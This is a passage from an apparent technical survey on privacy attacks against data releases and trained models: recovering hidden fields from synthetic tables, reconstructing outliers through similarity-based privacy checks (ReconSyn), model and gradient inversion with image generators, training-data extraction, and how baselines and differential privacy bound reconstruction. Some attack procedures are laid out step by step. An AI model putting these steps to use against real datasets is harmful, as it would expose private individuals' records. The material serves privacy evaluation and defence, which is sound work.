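| Years of education | −5 | −4 |
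| Relationship to head of household | −8 | −7 |

Rarity weighting could also inflate the ratio if outliers have rarer hidden values, since each correct guess would then score more. Two comparisons suggest that this is not the main cause. Always guessing the most common value gave ratios between 0.67 and 1.05, so the weighting did not favour outliers there, although this strategy never gets the high scores for rare values. Synthpop is a better control because the people, weights and attack were the same as for the diffusion model. Its mean score was also similar, but its ratio was 1.0.

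The ratio is also limited because it covers only people in the training data. An attacker may also find it easier to guess facts about unusual people who were never in the data, and the ratio does not subtract that advantage. For income, the attacks did 11 points better on outliers, but guessing the most common bracket also did better on them by a similar margin, so the gap comes from the population and not from the release.

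Golob and colleagues ran one test that compared training records with unseen ones in each group. They used the attack's success on a record as evidence that the record was in the diffusion model's training data, and measured the result by AUC, the probability that a random training record scores higher than a random unseen one, where 0.5 is chance. The AUC was 0.71 for outliers and 0.63 for everyone else. This suggests that the diffusion model leaks more about the outliers it trained on, but it does not show how much of the ratio would remain after subtracting the scores of unseen outliers.

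### Different attacks flag different people

The usual membership test for synthetic tables checks whether any synthetic row is unusually close to the target. Averaged over a whole release, this test and the one based on reconstruction identify the same methods as risky, but they rank individuals differently. For the diffusion model, the correlation between the two rankings of the 10,000 training records was 0.41. The tests placed 3,269 people in opposite halves of the rankings, compared with about 5,000 expected if the rankings were unrelated.

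The distance test finds people whose rows the model has nearly copied, often ordinary people with rare hidden values. The reconstruction test finds people with unusual public fields whose hidden values the model has captured without closely copying their rows. A publisher who runs only one of these tests will miss many of the people the other would find.

*Achilles' Heels* (Meeus, Guepin and colleagues, 2023) ranks records by their distance to their nearest neighbours, to find the most exposed ones without attacking every record. The researchers compared this method with random choice and two simpler rules on two census datasets, selecting ten records with each. They then ran a membership attack on the selected records, using synthetic tables from two generators. The AUC was on average 7.2 percentage points higher for the records their method selected than for those the other methods selected.

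A shortlist of the records with the highest Achilles scores is useful but incomplete. *The DCR Delusion* (2025) describes a membership attack on 1,000 Adult records, using synthetic tables from a generator based on a Bayesian network. The attack reached an AUC of at least 0.8 for 54 records and at least 0.6 for 200. The 100 records with the highest Achilles scores included more vulnerable records than a random 100 would, but missed many others, and a list of 100 could not have contained all 200. Every synthetic table in this test had passed the common distance-based privacy checks.

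### Recovering outliers through the privacy checks

The checks used to show that synthetic data is private can themselves leak records. Companies that sell synthetic data often compare each synthetic row with its nearest real row and declare the table private if the distances are not suspiciously small. *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics* (Ganev and De Cristofaro, 2023) examined twelve providers and found five that rely on such checks and do not support differential privacy. The paper's attack, ReconSyn, requires that the attacker can generate as many rows as they like and see the scores from the checks, but it needs no facts about any target.

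The attack has three stages:

1. Generate a large sample, sort it into clusters, and treat the smallest clusters as the regions where outliers lie.
2. Generate more rows in those regions and submit them to the checks. A distance of zero means that a row exactly matches a training record.
3. Take the near misses and correct them one field at a time. If changing a field increases the distance, the field was already right. Otherwise, try other values until the distance reaches zero.

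The checks report only summary scores for a whole table, but the attacker can work out a single candidate row's distance by submitting it with 100 copies of a common row whose distance they already know.

ReconSyn recovered between 78% and 100% of the outliers across five generators and four datasets. Every match was certain because the checks had confirmed it. On simplified images of handwritten digits, the second stage recovered nothing, but the third stage recovered at least 80% of the outliers to within one pixel.

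The attack succeeded mainly because of the checks. Ganev and De Cristofaro also attacked a sampler that drew from the true population distribution and never saw the training data, and they still recovered 95% of the outliers in the training set. Training the generators with differential privacy did not help, even at ε = 0.1, because the checks still compared every submitted row with the real data.

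The researchers deliberately directed the attack at outliers, so the recovery rate of 78–100% does not by itself show that outliers were especially exposed. In an appendix, they tried to recover any training record from a version of Adult with 14 fields, using a quarter as many rounds of sampling and correcting fewer fields per row. They then tried to recover outliers with the same reduced effort.

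| Generator | Any training record, reduced effort | Outliers, reduced effort | Outliers, full effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrivBayes | 98% | 95% | 95% |
| MST | 91% | 74% | 90% |
| DPGAN | 85% | 51% | 78% |
| PATE-GAN | 85% | 50% | 81% |
| CTGAN | 84% | 48% | 80% |
| Average | 89% | 64% | 85% |

The appendix text gives the first and last averages as "0.89%" and "0.85%", but the tables show they are fractions, meaning 89% and 85%. At equal effort, the outlier rate was about 0.7 times the rate for all records. Outliers were harder to recover because the attack starts from generated rows, and generators rarely produce rows in sparse regions.

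In the random forest attack, by contrast, the attacker already knows who the target is and has some of their details. Those details narrow the possibilities most when the target is unusual. Whether outliers are more exposed therefore depends partly on whether the attacker starts with a target or has to find one.

The two studies also define outliers differently. Golob and colleagues chose 10% of people as outliers based on their public fields, while Ganev and De Cristofaro grouped records into ten clusters using every field and treated the smallest cluster, 116 records, as the outliers.

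### Recovering a field for everyone

Early attacks on synthetic tables seemed to threaten only unusual people. In a membership test by Stadler and colleagues, four of five outliers were vulnerable, while five randomly chosen people were almost perfectly protected. *A Linear Reconstruction Approach for Attribute Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data* (Annamalai, Gadotti and Rocher, 2023) describes this result and proposes an attack that targets all records at once. The attack extends the arithmetic used to work out a neighbour's age from a city block's average.

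The attacker wants to know one yes-or-no field, such as whether each patient smokes, and knows every other field for everybody in the original table. Suppose that Anna and Ben are the only two people in one group defined by known fields, Ben and Carl are the only two in another, and Anna and Carl are the only two in a third. In the synthetic table, 55%, 45% and 90% of these groups smoke. Multiplying by two gives estimates of how many real smokers each group contains:

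$$a+b\approx1.1,\qquad b+c\approx0.9,\qquad a+c\approx1.8.$$

Here a, b and c equal 1 if Anna, Ben and Carl, respectively, smoke and 0 if they don't. The solution is a = 1.0, b = 0.1 and c = 0.8. After rounding, the attacker concludes that Anna and Carl smoke and Ben does not. The real attack uses thousands of groups whose estimates conflict, so the attacker searches for the values between 0 and 1 that minimize the total error. The attack can work even if the generator copies no rows, as long as the statistics are accurate for enough overlapping groups.

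Annamalai and colleagues separated leakage from good guessing by choosing a random person, replacing their hidden field with the result of a coin flip, and then generating the synthetic table. Without the table, a guess would be right 50% of the time on average. They ran this test 500 times on samples of 1,000 records from two datasets, a census survey of Californians and a log of fire department calls.

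The generator RAP, which adjusts synthetic rows until their statistics match the real ones, was the most exposed. The attack's accuracy depended strongly on the number of published rows.

| Synthetic rows published by RAP | Accuracy, census survey | Accuracy, fire department calls |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55.4% | 54.8% |
| 1,000 | 72.2% | 73.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 87.4% | 94.8% |

A larger synthetic table has less sampling error, so its statistics come closer to the generator's estimates. A publisher who tests a small sample and then releases a million rows will underestimate the risk. The attack's accuracy stayed near 50% at every table size for CTGAN, which trains two neural networks against each other, but CTGAN's tables also had large statistical errors. Making RAP differentially private at ε = 10 reduced the attack's accuracy on the census survey by 38.4 percentage points, to no better than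 chance.

These results show that ordinary people can be exposed, but they do not give an outlier ratio, because Annamalai and colleagues did not separate typical from unusual targets. Their procedure also limits any comparison between the two groups. Each target's known fields had to be unique in the table, which excludes people who share all of those fields with someone else. The coin flip can make a typical record unusual, because when the other fields strongly predict the hidden one, about half of the targets end up with a value that does not fit.

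The linear attack has less of an advantage against other targets. Golob and colleagues hid one yes-or-no field at a time in the 10,000-row Adult data, without the coin flip. Averaged over all their release methods, the linear attack scored 67.9 for income and 76.1 for sex, while a small neural network scored 71.8 and 80.6. Without the coin flip, a predictor benefits from everything the table reveals about people in general, and the linear attack uses that information less directly.

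## Attacks that favour typical records

The attack through the privacy checks recovered outliers less often than other records, and many attacks on images and text share this weakness. A release seldom determines a record completely, so the attacker fills the gaps with a prior, meaning knowledge of what such data usually look like. The prior pulls guesses towards typical values, which should make unusual records harder to reconstruct than typical ones.

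An example with a single field gives a sense of the size of this effect. Suppose the attacker knows that patients' weights, in standard deviations from the average, follow a bell curve. The release gives a noisy reading of one patient's weight, and the noise has variance v. The guess with the smallest average squared error over all patients is the reading divided by 1 + v. For a patient whose true weight is w, the average squared error of that guess is

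$$\frac{v^2w^2+v}{(1+v)^2}.$$

| True weight | Variance of the noise | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.50 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

With equal noise, the error for the extreme patient is eight times as large. The errors are equal only when the noise variance for the extreme patient is about a sixth as large. Some unusual records do produce a clearer signal, for example through a large residual or dual weight. Whether the signal or the prior matters more depends on the attack.

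### Model inversion with an image generator

The pixel-by-pixel search that Fredrikson and colleagues used on faces tends to yield unrealistic images on deep networks. Newer attacks therefore search only among images that a generator can produce. A generator is a neural network that turns a short list of numbers, called a latent code, into a picture. The attacker trains one on public images, or downloads one, and then proceeds as follows:

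1. Choose a class, such as one person's name, and draw a random latent code.
2. Generate the image for that code and run the target model on it.
3. Adjust the code to raise the model's confidence in the class while keeping the image realistic.
4. Repeat until the confidence stops rising, then start again from another random code.

*Confidently Wrong* (2026) writes the search as

$$z^*=\arg\min_z\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{id}}\big(T(G(z)),c\big)+\gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{prior}}(z;G).$$

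Here z is the latent code, G the generator, T the target model and c the class. The first term is small when T confidently assigns the image to c, the second is small when the image is realistic, and γ sets the balance between them.

This formula doesn't refer to a particular training image. Any picture with the features that distinguish the person from everyone else scores well, so the search returns a general likeness. According to *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025), searching through a generator also discards the parts of each adjustment that would lead away from the images the generator can produce. An unusual detail that the generator never learned is therefore likely to be lost, even if the target model responds to it.

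Li, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *A Sample-Level Evaluation and Generative Framework for Model Inversion Attacks*, studied which training images these attacks recover. They trained classifiers on 50,981 photographs of 1,000 people and gave the attacker a generator trained on other faces. In one test of a leading attack, Plug & Play, a separate classifier recognized the intended person in 97.7% of the reconstructions, but the reconstructions covered 32% of the training photographs. For a classifier of dog breeds with the same network design, the corresponding figures were 45.7% and 5.7%. Li and colleagues attribute the lower success on dogs to the dogs' varied poses, positions and backgrounds, whereas the faces were aligned and cropped.

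They also proposed a score that averages over the training images. Each reconstruction counts only towards the training image it most resembles, and a training image with no matched reconstruction scores zero. Suppose two reconstructions are closest to photograph A, at distances of 0.3 and 0.5, one is closest to B at 0.4, and none is closest to C. If each photograph scores 1/(1 + distance) for its best match, the scores are 0.77, 0.71 and 0, with an average of 0.49.

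By this matching rule, most training photographs had no reconstruction, and the unmatched ones usually had more complex features. This fits the idea that a prior favours typical records, but the evidence is indirect because Li and colleagues judged complexity from the pictures and did not compute an outlier score. The matching rule can also leave an ordinary photograph unmatched when a near copy of it is slightly closer to every reconstruction. Some photographs also go unmatched because many search runs end at almost the same image. Fine-tuning the generator with help from the target model raised coverage of the faces from 32% to 39%.

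The reconstructions draw on more than the attacker's prior. Wen, Liu and colleagues, who surveyed reconstruction attacks and benchmarked ten of them, replaced the attacker's public images with a similar but different collection. Generator-based attacks became only moderately worse. In another test, some of the training faces had a black square in one corner. Two attacks clearly reproduced the square, and one of them used no outside images. An attack can therefore recover a feature that is foreign to ordinary photographs if the model has learned it strongly, as it may when many training images share it.

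Some attackers also adapt the prior during the attack. The survey *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024) describes a method that keeps the reconstructions on which the target model's predictions are stable and fine-tunes the generator to produce more images like them. This narrows the gap between the public and private data. It probably helps less with a class's most unusual members, because the fine-tuning starts from what the attack has already recovered.

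### Gradient inversion with a generator

In federated learning, a common attack adjusts a random image until its gradient matches the one that a client, such as a phone or hospital, sent to the server. Different images can produce the same gradient, so the matching image may not be the right one. *Gradient Inversion with Generative Image Prior* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reduced this ambiguity by searching a generator's latent code. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values, while the latent code of a small generator may have only 100.

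The smaller search is easier, but it can return only images that the generator can produce. Jeon and colleagues proved, for a standard type of network and assuming that only the true image matches the gradient perfectly, that the reconstruction error shrinks to zero as the generator's best approximation of the image improves. The proof guarantees little for images that the generator approximates badly. When they attacked photographs of faces with a generator trained on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10, searching the latent code failed completely. Their full attack, GIAS, also adjusts the generator's parameters for each image. This helped, but a generator trained on suitable data still did better.

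*Gradient Inversion Transcript* (2025) includes a test that varies how closely the client's data matches the attacker's. The attacker trained on one collection of faces, and the client held either faces from the same collection or photographs of Japanese women from another. The measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic version of mean squared error. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a PSNR of 20 decibels means a mean squared error of 0.01, and a drop of 3 decibels doubles the error.

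| Attack | Same collection | Other collection | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIAS, which searches a generator | 17.7 dB | 13.8 dB | 4.0 dB |
| Learning to Invert, which maps gradients to images | 17.6 dB | 15.2 dB | 2.4 dB |
| Gradient Inversion Transcript, which also maps gradients to images | 17.9 dB | 15.5 dB | 2.4 dB |

All three attacks did worse on the unfamiliar faces, perhaps partly because those photographs were harder to reconstruct. The photographs also had a different resolution. The attack that searches a generator got worse by the most, as expected for an attack with a strong prior. The same paper reports that its own method recovered images with large areas of uniform colour better than images with complex structures or several objects. Li and colleagues saw a similar pattern in model inversion.

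Attacks that use a generator can sometimes work on images unlike those the generator was trained on. *GIFD* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used a generator trained on ImageNet photographs to attack pictures of guitars, elephants and horses in three styles, with 15 pictures per style. It compared this attack with one that has no generator and assumes only that neighbouring pixels are similar.

| Style | No generator | GIAS | GIFD |
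|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 15.7 dB | 20.5 dB | 21.9 dB |
| Cartoons | 15.9 dB | 19.0 dB | 22.8 dB |
| Art paintings | 18.3 dB | 17.3 dB | 19.3 dB |

The generator in GIAS improved reconstructions by 4.8 decibels on photographs and 3.1 on cartoons, but worsened them by 1.1 on paintings. Fang and colleagues' method, GIFD, did better on all three. It first searches the latent code, then the signals at successive layers inside the generator, staying within a set distance of the previous solution. This widens the range of images the attack can return, which weakens the prior but does not remove it.

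An attack that uses a generator can also score fairly well with almost no information about the record. Fang and colleagues tested an older attack that searches only the latent code. On faces it scored 15.1 decibels with a clean gradient and 14.9 after the client added heavy noise, while GIFD fell from 21.3 to 13.7. Fang and colleagues explain that the older attack still drew well-formed faces, even though they differed greatly from the originals. An attack could score well on a typical face this way because the face resembles the prior, even if the gradient revealed nothing about it.

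### Whether a larger gradient compensates

Outliers that a model predicts badly have large gradients, which could offset the prior's bias against them. In a batch, the client sends the average of all the images' gradients, and a badly predicted image has a larger share of that average. Bouros and Liavas (2026), in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, derive the exact shares for a fully connected layer, in which every unit receives every input. The attacker divides a unit's weight gradient by its bias gradient (the one for the unit's constant term) and obtains

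$$u=\sum_i\frac{\delta_i}{\sum_k\delta_k}\,x_i,$$

where xᵢ is the input from image i and δᵢ is that image's error signal, or how much its error changes when the unit's signal changes. If an ordinary photograph has an error signal of 0.1 and an outlier has 0.9, the result is one-tenth the ordinary photograph and nine-tenths the outlier. The attacker sees something close to the outlier without searching at all.

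Experiments on ImageNet show a similar advantage. The attack in *See through Gradients* (2021) uses no generator and takes its prior mainly from batch normalization statistics, the averages and variances of the network's internal signals. In random batches of 48 photographs, about 28% of the reconstructions were closer to their own original than to any other photograph in the collection. When the researchers instead built batches from the photograph with the largest gradient in each class, this share nearly doubled.

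This result is limited as evidence about outliers for two reasons. An image with a large gradient may look ordinary, because a large gradient means only that the network predicts the image badly. The identification test also favours distinctive images, since even a poor reconstruction of a strange photograph may be closer to the original than to any other image. However, every image in the selected batches had a large gradient, so the improvement did not come from outliers masking ordinary images in the same batch.

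*Beyond Gradients* (2022) found that attacks on trained models recover far fewer images than attacks on untrained ones, because gradients shrink as the model learns. Models usually fit typical records first, so badly fitted records should become easier to reconstruct relative to typical ones as training continues, even while the overall success rate falls.

A large gradient can help only if the search can reach the image. An attacker who searches only the latent code of a face generator will not recover a painting of an elephant, however large the painting's gradient. If the attacker can also change the generator's parameters, its inner signals or the pixels, a strong gradient can pull the result away from the prior. None of these experiments varied both gradient size and distance from the generator's training data, so they do not show how large a gradient this would take.

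### Extraction from image and language generators

In an extraction attack on a generator, the attacker prompts it many times and looks for outputs that copy its training data. Repeated content is the easiest to extract, because training on each copy makes the model more likely to output it. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* that language models generate a passage that appears ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appears once.

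In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023) attacked Stable Diffusion, a public model that generates pictures from captions, using the captions of its 350,000 most duplicated training images. They generated 500 pictures for each caption. If many of the 500 were nearly identical despite different random starting points, the model had probably memorized an image. They found 94 near-exact copies of training images this way, and most of the copied images had appeared at least 100 times in the training data.

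They also searched for unusual images. They summarised each training image's content numerically, computed its average distance to its 1,000 nearest neighbours, and then prompted the models with the captions of the most isolated images.

| Model | Most isolated images tried | Images extracted |
|---|---|---|
| Imagen, a larger model from Google | 500 | 3 |
| Stable Diffusion | 10,000 | 0 |

Each of the three images extracted from Imagen had appeared only once in its training data, so extraction does not require repetition, at least from a model with enough capacity. Carlini, Hayes and colleagues suggest that Imagen memorized more because it was larger and had trained for longer on a smaller dataset. Three successes in 500 attempts do not show that isolated images are easier to extract than typical images that also appear once. That comparison would require a matching search on typical images.

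In this test, the caption describes the target to the attacker and steers the generator toward outputs it would otherwise rarely produce, much as known public fields point to an unusual person in a synthetic table. An attacker who sampled without captions would mostly see common content.

Later work complicates the link between repetition and exposure. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, found that some models still reproduce training images even after their developers removed duplicates. Many of these images are templates, such as one product photograph that appears with different patterns, which a search for exact duplicates misses. For text, Prashanth and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, distinguish passages that a model repeats because they were common in training, passages it can complete because they follow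 a predictable pattern, and rarer passages that neither reason explains. A model that correctly continues a list of consecutive numbers may never have stored the list, so counting such passages as extracted text makes typical content look more exposed than it is.

### The 2025 benchmark of high and low memorization

Wen, Liu and colleagues compared models that had memorized their training data to different degrees. They trained classifiers on between 1,000 and 20,000 photographs of the same 1,000 people and estimated the average memorization score of the first 1,000 photographs. The average fell from 1.00 with the smallest training set to 0.30 with the largest.

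Their measures gave conflicting results about which models leaked more. One measure, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), compares the overall statistics of two sets of images, and a lower value means the sets are more similar. For Revealer, an attack that searches a generator, FID improved from 117 to 93 as memorization fell. The researchers also took 1,000 photographs that appeared in all six training sets and asked GPT-4o, an AI model from OpenAI, which of six reconstructions most resembled each original. If the training set made no difference, each would be chosen about 17% of the time.

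| Attack | Chosen from the 1,000-photograph model | Chosen from the 20,000-photograph model |
|---|---|---|
| Revealer | 33.5% | 5.3% |
| KEDMI | 28.1% | 4.7% |
| PLGMI | 28.3% | 7.6% |
| PLGMI, on a pre-trained model | 44.6% | 2.6% |

The trend between the two ends was uneven. For one newer network design, the model trained on 2,000 photographs won most often (36.9%), while the one trained on 1,000 won only 12.0%.

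Wen, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 on 1,000 to 20,000 passages and prompted it with the first three words of each. They scored the completions with BLEU, which measures overlap in short word sequences and equals 1 for identical text. As the training set grew, the score fell from 0.61 to 0.10 on short film reviews and from 0.41 to 0.26 on news items.

These comparisons are between models, so they do not show that the most memorized records within one model are the easiest to reconstruct. The design of the face experiment also explains much of the result. With 1,000 photographs of 1,000 people, each person has one photograph. A model trained without it cannot learn the person's name, so a memorization score of 1.00 is almost automatic. A general likeness of the person also resembles their only photograph. With 20 photographs per person, the same attack returns a blend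 that may not closely match any of them. An attack that favours typical members of a class can therefore expose a record that is the only member of its class.

### When to expect each direction

The direction of the difference depends on the attacker's starting point, the freedom of the search and the number of similar records.

| Typical or repeated records are likely to be recovered better when | Unusual records are likely to be recovered better when |
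|---|---|
| the attacker searches only the latent code of a generator trained on public data | the search can return any image, and precise parameters or gradients constrain the result |
| noise or a large batch leaves little signal about any one record | the record has a large error, so its share of the signal is large |
| the target is a class with many varied members | the record is the only member of its class, or nearly so |
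| the attacker samples freely from a generative model | the attacker has a caption or other facts that point to the record, and the model has the capacity to memorize a single copy |

Conditions from both columns can hold at once. When a hospital fine-tunes a public model on a few scans of a rare disease, the small class raises their exposure. But if the only available generator was trained on healthy scans, it may be unable to generate images of the disease, which lowers the attack's success. An evaluator can separate the two effects by repeating the attack with a generator trained on scans similar to the rare ones. If the rare scans then become much easier to recover, the attacker's poor prior was protecting them, and an attacker with a better prior could remove that protection.

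## What an error means without a baseline

Someone who has never seen a hospital's data can guess a typical patient's weight fairly closely by using the population average. An attack with the same error has gained nothing from the hospital's model. A reconstruction error is evidence of leakage only when compared with a baseline error, which is the error of the best guess possible if the target had not been in the data. The gain over baseline is the baseline error minus the attack's error. For hit rates, it is the attack's rate minus the baseline rate.

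Suppose an attacker reconstructs patients' weights from a published model, and the baseline is to guess the average weight for every patient. The errors below are in units of 10 kg.

| Group | Baseline error | Attack error | Gain over baseline | Share of baseline error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inliers | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 10% |
| Outliers | 6.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 67% |

The attacker's guesses of patients' weights are off by 9 kg for inliers and 20 kg for outliers, so inliers look more exposed if we consider only the attack errors. But the model improved the attacker's guesses by only 1 kg for inliers and by 40 kg for outliers, so a hospital that relied on the attack errors alone would protect the wrong group.

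The gain and the share of error removed can also rank the two groups differently. If the attack cut the inliers' error from 1.0 to 0.1 and the outliers' from 6.0 to 5.0, the gains would be 0.9 and 1.0, but the shares would be 90% and 17%. The same choice arises with success rates. Kulynych and colleagues use the plain difference and note that other researchers divide it by one minus the baseline. An attack that raises success from 90% to 95% gains 5 points by the first measure and 50% by the second.

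The outliers' gain of 4.0 may overstate the attack's success. Outliers are far from the average by construction, so the average is a bad guess for them. A few ordinary facts, such as height and age, would give a better one. Some of the 40 kg may come from those facts rather than the model.

### Four baselines

| Baseline | What it assumes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Population average or commonest value | The attacker knows the overall distribution and nothing about the target | The gain includes whatever the target's known fields would have revealed anyway |
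| Nearest known record | The attacker holds similar records and can pick the closest | Real attackers cannot pick it without seeing the target |
| A predictor that never saw the target | The attacker has comparable data from elsewhere | The result depends on the quality of that data and of the predictor |
| The same attack on held-out people | The evaluator has unused records from the same population | Population facts that the attacker learned from the release count as known already |

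The average or most common value is a baseline that takes seconds to compute. Golob and colleagues report it with two others, a random value from the released column and a row-for-row copy of that column. All three usually scored about 10.5 on the Adult census data, but a baseline taken from the release can include the leak it is meant to help measure. Copying a table made by rank swapping, a de-identification method that exchanges values between rows, scored 49.3 because the method had left most columns untouched, so the copy contained the original values in their original order.

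Image studies sometimes add a weaker reference. *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle, 2023) uses the distance between two images of random noise, a mean squared error of about 0.17 for pixels between 0 and 1. Against that reference, even the failed attack by Balle and colleagues on handwritten digits looks good, although its error of 0.0695 is three times the average distance to the nearest known image.

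Balle and colleagues preferred the nearest known record as a baseline. They call it an oracle because only someone who can see the target could choose the closest known image. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, the baseline's average error was 0.0291, compared with 0.0049 for their attack. When they switched the attacked network to ReLU units, a common type, the attack's error rose to 0.0324 and they counted it as a failure.

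The threshold of 0.0232 is an average over 1,000 targets, so it is too loose for typical images and too strict for unusual ones. Suppose a plain handwritten 1 has a near twin among the known images at a distance of 0.005, and the closest known image to an odd-looking 8 is at 0.060. An attack with an error of 0.015 on the 1 passes, though copying the twin would give a smaller error. An attack with an error of 0.030 on the 8 fails, though its error is half the distance to the nearest known image. Comparing each error with the distance to that image's own nearest neighbour reverses both results. An error below that distance still doesn't strictly prove leakage, because an attacker can combine known records. If two known patients weigh 70 and 90 kg and the target weighs 80 kg, each known record is off by 10 kg, but their average is exactly right.

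The natural baseline for attribute inference is a predictor fitted to data that excludes the target. Statisticians routinely fill gaps in medical data by imputation, which means predicting a missing value from the known fields. Golob and colleagues cite a finding by Jayaraman and Evans that attribute inference against trained models largely reduces to imputation, and they argue that the same holds for released tables. Fitting MissForest, a standard imputation tool, to the release is essentially their random forest attack. A better imputation method is therefore a better attack, and the fair comparison is with the same method fitted without the target.

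This baseline depends on how much the attacker knows about the target. Kulynych and colleagues describe a medical table with a column for HIV status. A "marketer", who targets nobody in particular, can guess only from how common HIV is. A "journalist" can look up the target's demographics first. Suppose 1% of all patients and 20% of those in the target's demographic group are HIV-positive, and an attacker with the release is right 25% of the time when they name someone in that group as positive. The release then adds 24 percentage points for the marketer and 5 for the journalist.

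The same logic applies when an attacker receives an extra signal, such as an explanation alongside each prediction. Oksuz and colleagues compare the attacker with and without the explanation, holding the predictions, prior knowledge and number of queries fixed. Many studies also change the search method or the querying strategy, so they cannot attribute all of the improvement to the explanation.

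### Reconstruction robustness

A baseline also makes it possible to turn a privacy guarantee into a limit on reconstruction. Balle and colleagues call a training procedure (η, γ)-reconstruction-robust if no informed adversary can get within an error of η of the target with a probability above γ. The target comes from a prior π, a distribution that describes what the attacker knows beforehand. The baseline is the success rate of the best fixed guess, made without looking at the model:

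$$\kappa(\eta)=\sup_{z_0}\Pr_{Z\sim\pi}\big[\ell(Z,z_0)\le\eta\big].$$

Here ℓ is the error measure and z₀ is the guess. If the attacker has narrowed the target down to ten equally likely photographs and only an exact match counts, κ is 10%. Balle and colleagues proved that under ε-differential privacy γ is at most κ times e^ε, which gives 27% at ε = 1. Whether 27% is good protection depends on κ, because the attacker's gain would be small over a baseline of 25% and very large over a baseline of 1%.

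At ε = 10 the same formula gives no limit at all, since 10% times 22,000 is far above 100%. Hayes and colleagues obtained a much tighter limit for DP-SGD by working directly with the noise. Their informed adversary also sees every noisy gradient during training. In the simplest case, where every step uses the whole dataset, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. The attacker subtracts the known records' gradients, which leaves the target's gradient plus noise.
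2. For each candidate photograph, the attacker measures how strongly the remainder points in the direction of that candidate's gradient.
3. In units of the noise, this reading averages √T/σ for the true target, where T is the number of training steps and σ the noise level. It averages about 0 if the target was absent.
4. The limit on success is the largest probability, with the target present, of any set of outputs that would have had a probability of only κ without it.

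Suppose √T/σ is 1 and κ is 10%. Without the target, the highest 10% of readings lie above 1.28. With the target, the readings centre on 1 and exceed 1.28 about 39% of the time, so no attack can succeed more often than that. The table compares this limit with the earlier one, in the version Balle and colleagues derived for this kind of noise.

| Baseline κ | Earlier limit | Limit by Hayes and colleagues | Largest possible gain |
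|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.6% | 9.2% | 8.2 points |
| 10% | 51.9% | 38.9% | 28.9 points |
| 60% | 100% | 89.5% | 29.5 points |

Hayes and colleagues tested the limit on image classifiers with ten candidates per target. At ε of 1, 10 and 100, their best attack came very close to it, while the earlier limit was trivial at 10 and 100. They also found that ε alone does not determine the risk. They held ε at 4 and varied the share of the data used in each training step. With 1% of the data per step, the limit was about 20% and the attack succeeded about 15% of the time. With 99%, the figures were about 35% and 32%. Random guessing among ten candidates succeeds 10% of the time, so the attack beat it by about 5 points in the first setting and 22 in the second.

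Kulynych and colleagues, whose bound covers any differentially private procedure, warn that a publisher can make the risk look smaller by choosing a convenient baseline. In the table, a publisher who assumes a baseline of 1% when a realistic attacker starts at 10% would report a largest possible gain of 8 points instead of 29. In a measured attack, by contrast, too low a baseline makes the leak look larger than it is. One remedy is to report the largest possible gain over all baselines, which for this amount of noise is 38 points, at a baseline of 31%.

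The limit is an average over targets drawn from the prior, so a publisher who wants separate limits for typical and unusual people needs a separate prior for each group.

### The memorization gap

When an evaluator can run the attack, the most direct baseline is the same attack on people who were not in the data. The memorization gap is the attack's success on training records minus its success on unseen records from the same population. In 2026, Golob and colleagues measured this gap on 1,000 rows of the Adult dataset. The attacker knew every field except whether a person's income was in the higher of two brackets. They averaged the scores over three attacks. Always guessing the most common bracket scores 50.

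| Release | People in the data | Held-out people | Memorization gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell suppression | 92.8 | 72.8 | +20.0 |
| Diffusion model (TabDDPM) | 86.4 | 72.9 | +13.5 |
| Rank swapping | 81.4 | 68.3 | +13.1 |
| Synthpop | 73.7 | 72.1 | +1.6 |
| MST, ε = 1 | 54.9 | 54.7 | +0.2 |

Both releases let the attacker guess the income of held-out people, whose records were not used for training, about equally well. With the diffusion model, the attacker does 13.5 points better on people in the training data than on held-out people. With Synthpop, the difference is 1.6 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A baseline that always guesses the most common value makes the two releases appear to differ only in degree, because the attacker beats it by 36 points with the diffusion model and 24 with Synthpop.

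A gap near zero is weaker evidence that a generator didn't memorize its data than a large gap is that it did. ARF, another generator, had a gap of 2.3 points that was also indistinguishable from zero, so with 1,000 rows a leak of a couple of points can go unnoticed. The gap also depends on the attack. In a related test on the same field, averaged over all release methods, a small neural network had the highest score, 70.1, with a gap of 2.5. A nearest-neighbour attack scored 63.7 but had a gap of 5.3, probably because it looks for copied rows while the network learns general patterns. An evaluator who keeps only the highest-scoring attack may therefore miss the clearest sign of memorization.

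Older disclosure scores don't include a baseline. Golob and colleagues computed a simplified version of one, which counts a person as disclosed if few others share their known fields, a lookup finds the right hidden value, and that value is rare. Synthpop scored higher (0.148) than rank swapping (0.089), which would make it the riskier method, but rank swapping had the larger memorization gap.

A gap for outliers requires held-out outliers, the comparison that the outlier ratio lacks.

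### Testing a reconstruction on a fresh dataset

The gap is based on the idea that a reconstruction counts only if a process that never saw the target could not have produced it. Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) found a flaw in fixed baselines like κ, then formally defined this idea in *Data Reconstruction*.

If each of ten images in a dataset is the Mona Lisa with probability one half and otherwise a photograph of a random citizen, an attacker who always guesses the Mona Lisa matches at least one image 99.9% of the time. With that success rate as the baseline, no attack can do noticeably better, so the comparison hides the leak even when an attack recovers a private citizen's photograph every time.

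Cohen and colleagues first tried a rule that counts a reconstruction only if its probability of matching a fresh dataset is below some cut-off. The cut-off has to change with the data. If the records are random bits and the attacker tries to recover one of them, every guess matches a fresh dataset half the time, so with a cut-off below one half, no reconstruction would count and every release would be judged safe.

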